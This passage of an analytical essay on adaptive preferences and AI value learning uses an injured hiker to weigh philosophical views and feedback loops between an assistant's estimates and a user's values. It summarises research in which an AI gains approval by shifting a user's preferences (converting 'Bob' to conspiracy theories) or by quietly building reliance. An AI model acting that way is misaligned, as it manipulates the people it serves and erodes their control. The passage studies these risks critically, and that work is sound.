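How much a learner can identify about a person's values depends on the kind of evidence it has. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines a reward as partially identifiable if several candidates are equally plausible given the feedback the learner received. A different kind of feedback may rule some of them out. Freedman and colleagues describe one that suits this problem, in which a person compares two courses of events and picks the better one. The person chooses only between those two, whether or not they could bring either about.

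A learner could ask the hiker to compare a rainy Saturday at choir practice with a sunny one. Everything else is equal, so their values differ by w, which cancelled out of every choice the hiker made. It could also ask whether the hiker would like to be at the ridge next Saturday if somebody took them there at no cost. This sets perceived control to 1 and the cost to 0 in the earlier calculation, so a hiker who values the view at 5 would say yes 99.3% of the time, and one who values it at 0 would say yes half the time. A "yes" raises the probability that the view is worth 5 from 50% to 67%, and a "no" lowers it to about 1%, however little control the hiker thinks they have.

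That calculation assumes the hiker's answer reflects what the view is worth to them. In Sjåstad's experiments, people who had just failed underestimated how happy success would make them, and a hiker who makes the same mistake may say no to a day they would love. If the council has just locked the gate, they may say yes to a day they would find disappointing. These distortions affect outcomes that people have lost or are afraid of losing, which are often the ones their behaviour reveals least about. The learner had to ask about the ridge because the hiker's behaviour had left the question open, so it can't use that behaviour to check the answer.

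## Should valuations that have adapted to a lack of control count?

Suppose a learner has solved every problem of inference. It knows that the hiker valued the hills at 8 out of 10 before the injury and values them at 3 now, and that both figures were sincere. If a charity offers the hiker either a handcycle or a year of singing lessons, the learner still has to decide which figure to use, and more evidence about how much the hiker wants each thing will not settle it.

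The answer depends partly on what has adapted. Perhaps only the hiker's predictions have changed, as happened to the people who failed in Sjåstad's experiments. A day on the ridge would then be as good as ever, but the hiker wrongly expects it to be worse. Or perhaps the hiker only says that hiking no longer matters, because friends stop looking sad when they hear it. In both cases the same things are good for the hiker as before, so a learner that adopted the 3 would be making a mistake by the hiker's own standards. A free trip to the ridge might reveal the mistake, though one outing on an unfamiliar machine would be weak evidence.

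Philosophers disagree mainly about the remaining case, in which the hiker really has stopped caring much about the hills and would get less out of them. If a good life is an enjoyable one, the hills are now worth less to the hiker and the learner should use the 3. If a good life means getting what one wants, the same follows, unless some wants don't count. But if it means being able to do worthwhile things, the hiker's feelings may have very little bearing on what the hills are worth.

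### Preferences formed behind one's back

In *Sour grapes*, Elster criticized utilitarianism, in the version where a society is judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. He pointed out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he can't have them, which makes his opinion a poor reason to keep them from him. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians would have no basis for choosing between policies.

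Elster argued that adaptive preferences lack autonomy, while preferences that people deliberately cultivate do not. On this view, a hiker's love of the choir counts if they set out to develop it, but their indifference to the hills doesn't count if their interest faded without their noticing. He also described a way to tell the two apart. Adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, often more than it needs to, whereas deliberate cultivation usually raises their opinion of what they can have. A hiker who says that the hills were never much fun has probably adapted, while one who says that both the hills and Bach are wonderful has probably cultivated the new preference deliberately.

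One difficulty with this standard is that very few people who have lost something could meet it if Brandtstädter and Rothermund are right that nobody can devalue a goal just by deciding to. Elster wrote in the original preface that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about people's ability to choose their own characters. Colburn's reply is that the decision has to be conscious, but the means can work without the person noticing. For example, a hiker who puts the maps in the attic in order to forget about them has still chosen to forget.

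The other difficulty is that Elster never defined autonomy. He treated it as whatever is left after removing desires formed in irrational ways, which can't explain why adaptation is one of those ways. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Covert influence interferes with this. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and the audience come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice, but the real cause is the advert, which works only while they don't know about it. The fox is in the same position, because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew his only reason was that he couldn't reach them.

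In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that none of this shows anything wrong with the preference. What first caused a preference can differ from what sustains it and from what justifies it. Someone who learns about the advert may still want an ice cream, because it is a hot evening and they like ice cream.

Bruckner had already defended adaptive preferences in 2009. Most people's tastes in food and work depend heavily on what was available to them, and we don't usually think less of those tastes as a result. On this view, an adaptive preference is worth acting on if the person would endorse it on reflection. Bruckner later added that the person must reflect on how they came to have the preference as well as on what they prefer. A learner could apply this by telling the hiker that they may have lost interest in hiking because they couldn't do it. If the hiker answers,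 "Probably, but I wouldn't want the old longing back," the 3 counts.

But people's reflection can adapt too. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On reflection she would side with obedience, yet her reluctance to wash up seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Bruckner's later requirement helps if she can see her upbringing from the outside, but not if it also taught her to approve of it. A stricter test could require her to know what every alternative life would be like, but hardly anyone's preferences would pass it.

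Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. For example, someone who dismisses hiking but still loves fresh air, hard exercise and long views, and who envies friends their week in the Alps, has preferences that don't fit together. A learner could discover this with a few questions, without knowing the preference's history. However, a hiker who had lost all interest in the outdoors would have coherent preferences, so this test is most likely to miss the people who have adapted most.

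### Contented people who lack things

The economist Amartya Sen worried that adaptation makes comparisons of people's well-being misleading. *Aspirations and human development interventions* (Conradie and Robeyns, 2013) explains his argument that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score well on happiness or satisfied desires if they have learned to want only what seems realistic. In Sen's words, feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A government that used satisfaction to decide who needed help would therefore give the least help to people who had given up hoping for it.

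Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being well nourished or taking part in a community. The hiker has lost a capability, however they feel about it, and a health service should not move them down the queue for a wheelchair because they are happier. But this doesn't mean the learner should go back to the 8, because many people who could walk up a hill never do, and Sen's view doesn't imply that they are wrong.

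Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter, and if the people concerned decide, those who have adapted may ask for very little. Conradie and Robeyns accept that the capability approach has this problem as much as utilitarianism does. Sen proposed public discussion, in which people have to give reasons for what they value and hear other people's. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead wrote a list of central capabilities, including health, bodily integrity, political participation and control over one's surroundings. In her view, if someone prefers to do without one of these because they have got used to lacking it, that preference does not count when a society decides what it owes its members.

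The usual objection to Nussbaum's list is that it lets an outsider overrule people about their own lives. One reply is that the list protects opportunities, which nobody has to use, so a person with enough food can still fast. This reply is convincing about what a state should guarantee. It helps less with the charity's offer, because the hiker can have only the handcycle or the singing lessons, and giving them the one they don't want means withholding the one they want.

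### Mistaking bad options for bad values

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader takes seriously the complaint that supposedly adaptive preferences are often a different culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions. A mother who gives her sons more food than her daughters may believe that girls deserve less, or she may love her children equally but expect to depend on her sons in old age. In the second case, she needs a pension more than a change in values.

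The philosopher Harriet Baber develops this second possibility in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017). She argues that critics of utilitarianism have misunderstood what a preference is. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless prefers the marriage to the street. She may still prefer a safe home of her own to either, even if she never does anything to get one. If so, a utilitarian can say that she is badly off because she isn't getting what she wants, without discounting her preferences. Her values then only seem to have adapted, because she can't act on them.

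This can't cover everyone, since some people would turn down the safe home. Baber accepts that there are real cases of adaptation but thinks they are rarer than many writers suggest. Khader mainly addresses what to do about them. According to a review of Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader thinks public institutions should intervene when women have "inappropriately adaptive preferences", and calls the method deliberative perfectionism. Roughly, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. The approach is perfectionist because flourishing does not depend on what each person wants, and deliberative because outsiders have to work with the people concerned to decide what to change.

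A critic can object that the outsider's idea of flourishing will just be the values of the outsider's own culture. Khader responds by keeping the idea minimal and starting from the assumption that people generally want to flourish, so an odd preference is a reason to ask about someone's circumstances before doubting their judgement. This makes outsiders less likely to bully people, but it leaves the test vague in borderline cases.

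Khader would presumably accept the hiker's valuation of 3, because singing instead of walking clearly doesn't threaten anyone's basic flourishing. If the hiker had stopped leaving the house and said they preferred it that way, the same test would give a reason to look further.

### Patients who expect to recover

Evidence about how people adapt to illness bears on whether satisfaction is a safe guide. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. For 41 of them the operation was reversible, and for 30 it was permanent. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, so the comparison is fairer than most. The patients answered questions one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. These are the averages for the 33 who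 answered both the first and last surveys and had not had their colostomy reversed by then:

| Measure | Permanent, one week → six months | Reversible, one week → six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.02 → 4.52 | 4.62 → 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10) | 5.32 → 6.89 | 5.50 → 5.29 |

The trends differed significantly on both measures. The two groups had similar symptoms, so living with the condition for longer was not enough to make people adapt. Smith and colleagues think the hope of recovery kept the second group from adapting, which fits the evidence that people resist a loss until it is final.

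A learner that took satisfaction as the measure of what is good for people might conclude that surgeons should make more colostomies permanent. Almost nobody would choose that, as Smith and colleagues themselves say. Sen's argument is usually about poverty, but it seems to apply here too, because the patients with better prospects were less satisfied.

The study is weaker than the table suggests. It was small, and it excluded patients once surgeons had reversed their colostomies, which 13 patients reported by the six-month survey. The 14 left in the reversible group were still waiting, and some of them may have been unhappy because of delays or complications rather than because of hope.

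The ratings of the permanent group may also have risen without their lives feeling any better. People answered the quality-of-life question by placing themselves on a ladder whose top rung was the best possible life for them. After a permanent operation, that life includes a colostomy. If people now think of the best possible life as less good than before, they will rate the same life higher. A drop of about 23% would be enough to raise a rating from 5.32 to 6.89 with nothing else changed. The life-satisfaction scale has a similar weakness, since one of its statements is "in most ways my life is close to my ideal".

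Psychologists call this kind of change scale recalibration, and it alters only what people say. It can't easily explain the dialysis patients' surprisingly normal moods, because a question about current mood doesn't refer to an ideal life. But nobody can tell from the colostomy study how much of the rise was recalibration and how much was real improvement, and neither could a learner that saw only the numbers.

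It is also unclear whether people judge a condition better while they have it or after it is cured. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They had lived both with and without a colostomy, so their low rating can't come from ignorance of what it is like. They might have forgotten how well they had coped, as the title suggests. Or the current patients' view may have been adaptive in Elster's sense and disappeared with the constraint. If people remember an illness as worse than it was, asking them after a cure will tend to favour the valuation they held before the illness.

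People don't always adapt as much as they expect. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly on three measures but reported little improvement. An assistant might therefore be wrong to tell the hiker not to bother with a handcycle because the longing will soon pass.

### How far do poor people lower their sights?

Sen's and Nussbaum's arguments matter most in practice if deprivation makes people want less. Clark (2007) reviewed the evidence in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* and concluded that deprivation does not always have this effect, and that when it does, the effect is often much less damaging than Sen and Nussbaum describe.

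Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?*, found that the less income people had, the less income they thought a person needed to get by and to live well. The same was true of education. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people who saw little use in schooling left early, or if richer households had more expensive obligations. But people who lived among more ill and disabled neighbours thought that a person needed better health to get by. People seem to value health, like security in Eastern Europe, more when it is scarce.

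Conradie and Robeyns report on a project in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town where many households survive on small government grants. Between 2005 and 2010, Conradie worked with a group of women on what they wanted from life. For one question, the women imagined a birthday party many years ahead, at the end of a good and happy life, and said what they had achieved. Their answers included having a child, moving out of the area, putting up a tombstone for a relative and studying at a university. Conradie and Robeyns found no sign that the women had adapted their aspirations to poverty, and 23 of the 25 women interviewed in 2010 had taken some initiative to pursue theirs.

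The project can't show what women in Khayelitsha want when nobody intervenes, because it had no comparison group and included weekly discussions of how race, class and gender hold women back. Conradie and Robeyns think those discussions may be why they found no adaptation. But the project suggests that low expectations, where they exist, may not be very firmly held.

It also gives an example of how actions can mislead. When the women had to choose one aspiration to work on, they all chose a joint project to earn money. A learner that observed only this stage would have concluded that the women cared about sewing and catering, and would have learned nothing about the university or the tombstone. Conradie and Robeyns themselves suggest that actions may be a truer sign of adaptation than words, because it is easy to say things without acting on them. In this case, though, what the women said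 seems to have been more informative about what they valued, and what they did about what they thought they could get.

Conradie and Robeyns compare the growth of aspirations to climbing a staircase. People often endorse a goal only once they have reached the one below it, and until then it carries an "impossibility tag". The hiker's 3 might reflect such a tag. After a month of riding a handcycle along a canal, the hiker could start to care about the ridge again.

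### Which of the hiker's valuations counts?

Applied to a hiker who has quietly lost interest in the hills, the positions come out roughly as follows.

| Position | What the learner should do | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elster and Colburn | Distrust the 3 | The hiker chose to try to care less |
| Bruckner | Use the 3 if the hiker stands by it | The hiker is dismayed to learn how it came about |
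| Sen and Nussbaum | Count the lost mobility, whatever the hiker's rating | The hiker can get about again and still stays at home |
| Khader | Use the 3 | The hiker's life has become so narrow that their health or friendships suffer |
| Baber | Find out how the hiker would rank the hills if they were within reach | The hiker would turn down an easy trip |

The reasons for distrusting the 3 may also apply to the 8. The hiker formed the earlier valuation while the hills were open to them, perhaps because they grew up nearby and had strong legs, and they may have been no more aware of those influences than of the later ones. The experiments on elections and tuition fees also found that people like an outcome more when it seems likely. If influences a person is unaware of disqualify a preference, they could disqualify both of the hiker's, and the learner would have neither to learn from.

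That seems a good reason to prefer Bruckner's test for someone like the hiker, who has friends, enough money and a life they chose. The test depends on what the person thinks of the change, and it treats the 3 and the 8 alike. It is less safe for someone like Friedman's obedient wife, whose standards for judging the change came from the people who benefit from it. In her case, it is an advantage that the capability approach doesn't depend on what she says, and that Khader's approach still requires somebody to talk to her.

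Lending the hiker a handcycle for a month would provide much of the missing evidence. It would show whether the hiker's interest in the hills returns when the constraint is removed, whether their predictions were wrong, and whether they prefer the hills to the choir when they can have both. But if Smith and colleagues are right about the colostomy patients, hope can stop people from coming to terms with a loss, and a hiker who has to return the handcycle may be worse off than one who never tried it.

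## Would assuming that people value what they control help an AI learn their values?

Until somebody lends the hiker a handcycle, a learner has no record of them trying to reach the ridge. It still needs a starting estimate of how much they care about the ridge, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine that estimate. The learner could use a controllability prior, the assumption that people care more about what they can influence. Before seeing any behaviour, it would then be fairly confident that the hiker cares about the choir and fairly doubtful that they care about the ridge.

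### The case for the prior

The best argument for the prior is that a learner must predict most of a person's values from a small sample of behaviour. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem and argues that it gets worse as AI becomes more capable. A program that only picks the next song has to predict someone's taste in music, but one that could affect almost anything would have to predict how people feel about almost everything, including disasters that have never happened.

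Starting at 50% for every outcome isn't neutral. If the learner considers 10,000 things the hiker has never pursued, such as owning a trombone or learning Icelandic, it will expect the hiker to care strongly about 5,000 of them. But most people who can't play the trombone never wanted to. People often have little control over something because they have little interest in it. In those cases, low control is evidence about what they value, even if losing control never changes what anyone wants.

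This argument depends on why the person lacks control. The hiker can't play the trombone because they never took it up, and can't reach the ridge because of an injury. The injury happened regardless of how much they loved the hills, so it isn't evidence of indifference. A prior based only on present control treats the two cases alike. Designers could also base it on the person's history, but the hiker's history would suggest that they value the ridge despite being unable to reach it.

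A second argument is about how wants form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed. The theory holds that values are influences on decisions. Rewards build up these influences, and particular situations activate them. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to people and to artificial agents. If shard theory is right, people should come to want the kinds of outcomes their actions have brought about, because reward can strengthen the actions that led to them. Some brain-imaging evidence fits this, because activity in one region at the front of the brain tracks rewards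 that depend on people's choices but not rewards that arrive regardless.

But animals also learn to want things they don't control. Pavlov's dogs salivated at signals that food was coming, though their actions didn't produce the food. In a 2024 project for a course on AI alignment, Rishika Bose found that shard theory resembles this general kind of conditioning but leaves out top-down influences. Those influences may make what people learn to value less tied to particular situations. Someone who has never left a city can come to care about wilderness by reading about it.

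Shard theory also links values to what a person's actions achieved in the past. The hiker climbed hills for most of their adult life, so the theory predicts a strong attachment to hills. That attachment may still exist but rarely surface, because nothing in the hiker's week now activates it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on developmental psychology and philosophy for a similar idea, that preferences take shape as people learn "which outcomes they can produce and pursue". But it also cites evidence that people tend to persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it, and that choosing changes preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. An AI's starting assumption that choosing changes preferences would therefore be least reliable for the things people care about most.

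Preferences can also adapt to circumstances without depending on control. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) simulated agents on a frozen lake made of square tiles. The agents started with no preferences. After each episode, they increased their preference for the situations they had encountered, then planned to encounter them again. When the lake stayed the same, the agents settled in a small part of it and came to prefer that part confidently. When the researchers kept rearranging the tiles, the agents stayed uncertain about what they preferred and kept exploring. The rule models how agents come to prefer what is familiar, since it counts whatever an agent encounters, whether or not the agent's own actions led there.

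The third argument, that blocked goals often lose importance, has the best psychological support. In one experiment, people valued an option less when it was permanently closed off, at least when the goal was modest. But Riddell's meta-analysis found no clear link between a sense of agency and giving up goals, and people seem to value safety and health more when they lack them. On this evidence, the prior has the right sign for some goals, mostly ones that people can replace, and the wrong sign for others. The evidence doesn't show how strong the prior should be for any of them.

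### What the prior does to the conclusion

The earlier calculation of what a weekend at home reveals shows how much depends on the prior's strength. The view from the ridge was worth either 0 or 5 to the hiker, who stayed at home. With perceived control of 0.05, a learner that started at 50% ended at 48%. Suppose a controllability prior starts it at 10% instead. Staying at home has a probability of 0.679 if the view is worth 5 and 0.731 if it is worth 0, so the learner ends at

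0.1 × 0.679 / (0.1 × 0.679 + 0.9 × 0.731) = 0.094

or about 9%. The conclusion has fallen by 39 percentage points, and almost none of that is due to behaviour. The weekend at home moved the first learner by two points and the second by less than one.

If the hiker had tried to reach the ridge, the second learner would have ended at about 12%. An assistant that suggests handcycles only when the probability is above 25% would therefore not suggest them to this hiker, whichever of the two things they did that weekend. With a 50% prior, it would have suggested them either way, so the designers' choice of prior determines whether this hiker gets the suggestion.

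More observation would correct a mistaken prior, but very slowly when perceived control is low. Suppose the view is worth 5 to the hiker, and the learner initially gives this a probability of 10%. If perceived control is 0.8, the learner needs about two weekends, on average, to get back to 50%. If perceived control is 0.05, it needs about 330, which is more than six years of weekends, even if each one counts as an independent decision. So the prior has the most influence when behaviour provides the least evidence about values, and a learner that only watches is unlikely to discover that its prior is wrong.

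A defender of the prior can reply that an assistant needs some starting estimate when it lacks evidence, and that 50% is also a guess. If only one in ten people in the hiker's position care that much about the view, then 10% is the right starting estimate, and an assistant that starts at 50% will bother nine people for every one it helps. This is a good reply, but it makes the prior a factual claim about how many people in that position still care, and none of the studies of blocked goals measured that.

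The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. The hiker can dismiss an unwanted suggestion in a few seconds, while someone who never hears about handcycles may never get back to the hills. Designers should allow for this when they decide how probable an interest must be before the assistant mentions it. If they adjust the prior instead, they will distort the learner's estimate for every other decision that uses it.

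The prior can also count the same loss twice. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself and each Impact term is the difference it makes to the expected value of something else. The formula already gives the hiker's unused boots no value. If designers apply a controllability prior to V as a whole, the learner discounts such means a second time. If they apply it only to r, they are assuming that ends lose value when people can't reach them, which is the disputed claim.

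### How the assumption could make itself true

The hiker's control depended on an injury, but an assistant that books someone's travel and manages their home also affects how much control they have. It will presumably put less effort into keeping an option open if it estimates that they value the option less. If people come to care less about what they can't control, the assistant's low estimate can then cause them to value the option less.

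As an invented example, suppose the hiker's trips to the hills start with an importance of 1. In each round, the assistant infers their importance correctly and leaves the hiker with control equal to 0.8 times that importance. The importance then moves halfway towards the hiker's control. In the first round, control is 0.8, so importance falls to 0.9. In the second, control is 0.72, so importance falls to 0.81. Importance falls by a tenth of its value each round, and after ten rounds it is 0.35.

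The assistant's inference was right in every round, so an audit that compared its estimates with the hiker's current values would find nothing wrong. Importance declines only if control affects importance and the assistant leaves control below importance. If either condition failed, importance would stay at 1. The assistant could leave too little control because its budget of time and money is limited, or because a controllability prior makes its estimates 20% too low.

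An early mistake can also have a permanent effect. Suppose the assistant wrongly infers an importance of 0.5 in the first round, but all its later estimates are accurate. In the first round it leaves the hiker with control of 0.4, and importance falls to 0.7. Importance then stays 22% lower than it would have been without the mistake. The assistant has no reason to correct anything, because the hiker's values have moved towards its mistaken estimate.

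These numbers assume that adaptation is quick and always goes in the same direction. A hiker who noticed the assistant dropping their trips might want those trips more, which would at least slow the loop. If adaptation is fully reversible, returning full control after the third round would raise importance from 0.73 to 0.86 in one round and to 0.93 in two.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a language model that wrongly infers a user's preference. The user ignores a suggestion to rest and keeps working, and the model concludes that they prefer to finish the report first. The paper argues that some drift would remain even under ideal conditions, but its account is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. An assistant could similarly wrongly assume that a hiker likes its plans just because the hiker has stopped objecting to them.

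### Models in which preferences change

An assistant that can change what people want needs a standard for judging its effect on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early formal treatment of this problem. Most models of value learning use one fixed reward function. The paper's model adds the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change, and gives each state of mind its own reward function.

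In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them, so the AI loses 100 points for the first one, but seeing it changes him, and he gives 100 points for each one after that. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where the change is irreversible, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring it about if the person's long-run ratings would be higher after the change than the best the AI could achieve without it.

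An assistant working for the hiker could face the same incentive. The hiker may give it poor ratings while they long for the hills, because it can't get them there, but be delighted with its choir bookings once they lose interest in hiking. The assistant would then get better ratings if it helped the hiker stop caring about the hills, and one way to do that would be to leave them with less control.

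Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have and find flaws in all of them. Five of these objectives would work out roughly as follows for the hiker.

| Objective | Whose valuation judges the assistant | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The hiker's at each moment | The assistant gains by making the hiker easier to please |
| Final reward | The hiker's at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
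| Initial reward | The hiker's at the start | It may keep pushing the hills after the hiker has sincerely moved on |
| Natural shifts | The ones the hiker would have had without the assistant | It treats unaided adaptation as the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the hiker could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that none of them objects to |

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI with a short horizon has less opportunity to change people, but it may also ignore delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first but destroys trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead is therefore the most likely to choose it.

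By their definition, an AI influences someone if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have had the AI done nothing. Oddly, this means that an assistant that lends the hiker a handcycle and revives their interest has influenced them, while one that leaves them to adapt to the loss of control has not. The definition is useful for detecting manipulation, but it can't settle whether the assistant should let a loss of control reshape the hiker's values. The model also doesn't specify how control affects those values, so designers would have to add that link.

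### How an assistant can take control by giving advice

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models how a person can lose control to an AI that can only talk. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, they can't work out the route alone. In the model, a fraction of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the assistant's messages can raise that fraction. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it earns less approval at the time. But people who rely on the assistant question it less, so they approve of its later answers more.

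In Oberman's worked example, a message that builds reliance loses the assistant 0.1 of approval. The first such message adds 0.01 to the approval the assistant gets in every later round, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the gains from the 14 later rounds total about 0.097, which is less than the loss. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains total about 0.102, which is more than the loss. If the relationship never ended, Oberman's formulas imply that the assistant would do best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour followed its advice.

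A safety check on each message would not catch this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Wiping the assistant's memory often enough removes the incentive, and an outside limit on its influence caps how much more control people can lose. Neither safeguard restores control people have already lost, and both make the assistant less useful, since a limit on influence applies to good advice too.

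Oberman's model covers only half of the loop, because the person in it wants the same things throughout. Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work. The assistant in the model also seeks approval rather than trying to infer values. If relying on an assistant made people care less about the decisions they had handed over, they might not miss the control they had lost.

### What real conversations show

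In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to rate each conversation for its potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. For instance, the assistant might confirm a delusion, judge whether someone's partner is abusive, or write a message that the user sends word for word.

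Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements, but they could only detect these if users expressed regret in the same conversation, so they would have missed users who didn't notice that their values had shifted.

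User ratings came from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that their actions or value judgements had been distorted. An AI that treats approval as evidence of what people value would therefore be misled most easily when users don't notice the problem. Users may also have good reasons to defer, and the ratings can't show how they would have rated a different answer.

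In this sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could have caused the rise, but so could a change in who gives feedback or a growing willingness to discuss personal crises with an AI. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. Their idea of empowerment also differs from control. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered in it, so someone could lose most of their options without being counted as disempowered.

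None of this work has measured the full loop, in which an AI's estimate of someone's values changes their control, their control changes their values, and the AI then learns from the result. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations individually and could not follow users across them. *CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants track changing preferences, deliberately excludes the loop. Its 480 main users are synthetic and change their preferences on a schedule. In separate sessions, participants all talked to the same neutral assistant, so that no system under test could shape the behaviour it would later interpret. This makes the comparison fair, but the benchmark would not penalise a system for wearing down its users' interests.

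*PRISM-X* (2026) collected data closer to what a test would need. It showed 530 people what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, asked whether the text still represented their preferences, and let them edit it. A study of the loop could do the same with people's goals. It would also need to record how much control people had over each goal and what their assistant had done about it between the two surveys.

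### Other ways to build the learner

A fixed controllability prior is the easiest design to use, because it requires no input from the person. To test it, researchers could ask people to rate the importance of things they can't currently do, make some of those things possible for a random half of the people, and see whether the prior predicted who would take the opportunity. The prior would be worth using if it predicted this better than both a 50% guess and the people's own ratings.

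Designers could instead let the learner estimate the link between control and value separately for each domain, without assuming its direction. Suppose it found that 50% of people care strongly about hobbies they largely control and 30% about hobbies they barely control, while for safety the figures are 60% and 80%. It would then start with a 30% chance that the hiker cares strongly about the ridge, and an 80% chance for a broken lock that the hiker can't fix.

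An AI could not learn how strongly control and value are linked from people's choices alone. Choices depend on perceived control multiplied by value, so a stronger link between the two can look the same as a different set of values. The AI would also need people's ratings of how important things are to them, which are imperfect, and records of how long ago they lost control, since wanting may rise before it falls. A correlation would be enough for guessing what a stranger values. But an assistant that decides how much control to leave someone needs to know how changing that control affects what they value. A correlation can't show this, because people also work to gain control over things they already care about, such as a hobby.

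A third design keeps separate estimates of how much the hiker wants the ridge, how good they expect it to be, and how good it would be if they got there. After failure, people in Sjåstad's experiments expected less happiness from success but were just as happy when they succeeded. A learner with a single number for value would have to treat one of those findings as noise. With separate estimates, it could conclude that the hiker has become pessimistic about the ridge but would still enjoy it. However, each estimate needs its own data, such as the effort people make, their forecasts, and their mood on the day, and the learner would have no mood data for outings that never happen. Designers would still have to decide which of the three valuations counts. Researchers could test this design by checking whether the three estimates together predict better than one number what people do with a restored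 option and how they feel about it.

De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy. Similarly, a learner that knew the hiker loved fresh air, long views and outings with friends could predict that the hiker would enjoy the ridge, without assuming anything about control. This seems a better response to scarce data than the controllability prior when an outcome serves other things the person cares about. This method can't help if the hiker loves the ridge for itself. It also repeats the person's mistakes, since the hiker may value something only because of a false belief about what it leads to.

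The most informative test is to restore control and see whether the person pursues the goal again. Suppose a borrowed handcycle raises the hiker's perceived control from 0.05 to 0.8. Even a learner that started with a 10% probability that the hiker still valued reaching the ridge would raise it to 83% if the hiker set out for the ridge on three weekends. If the hiker instead stayed home for a single weekend, the probability would fall below 1%. That drop would be too hasty if the hiker needed a month to learn to trust the handcycle, so the learner would also have to track how confident the hiker felt.

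Restoring control costs money and is sometimes impossible. It can also change the preference the learner is measuring. Kanwal and Tran argue that any attempt to elicit a preference is an intervention, and a month of riding could create a new enthusiasm instead of reviving the old one. This may not matter for planning next weekend, but it does matter for checking whether the learner's earlier estimate was right.

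One experiment could compare all of these designs. Suppose a charity has 100 handcycles for 200 people with injuries like the hiker's, and draws lots to decide who gets one now and who waits six months. Everyone first rates how much the hills matter to them and how much they would enjoy a trip, and each design predicts who will ride. If the people still waiting rate the hills lower after six months than the people with handcycles do, then control, or at least access, affects importance. To measure the loop, the researchers could let assistants built on the different designs decide how much help each person gets over several rounds, while an independent interviewer tracks what they value. The charity would also have to offer handcycles to people who had never asked for one, because people who had lost interest in the hills would not have applied.

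## Can an AI give people control instead of learning what they value?

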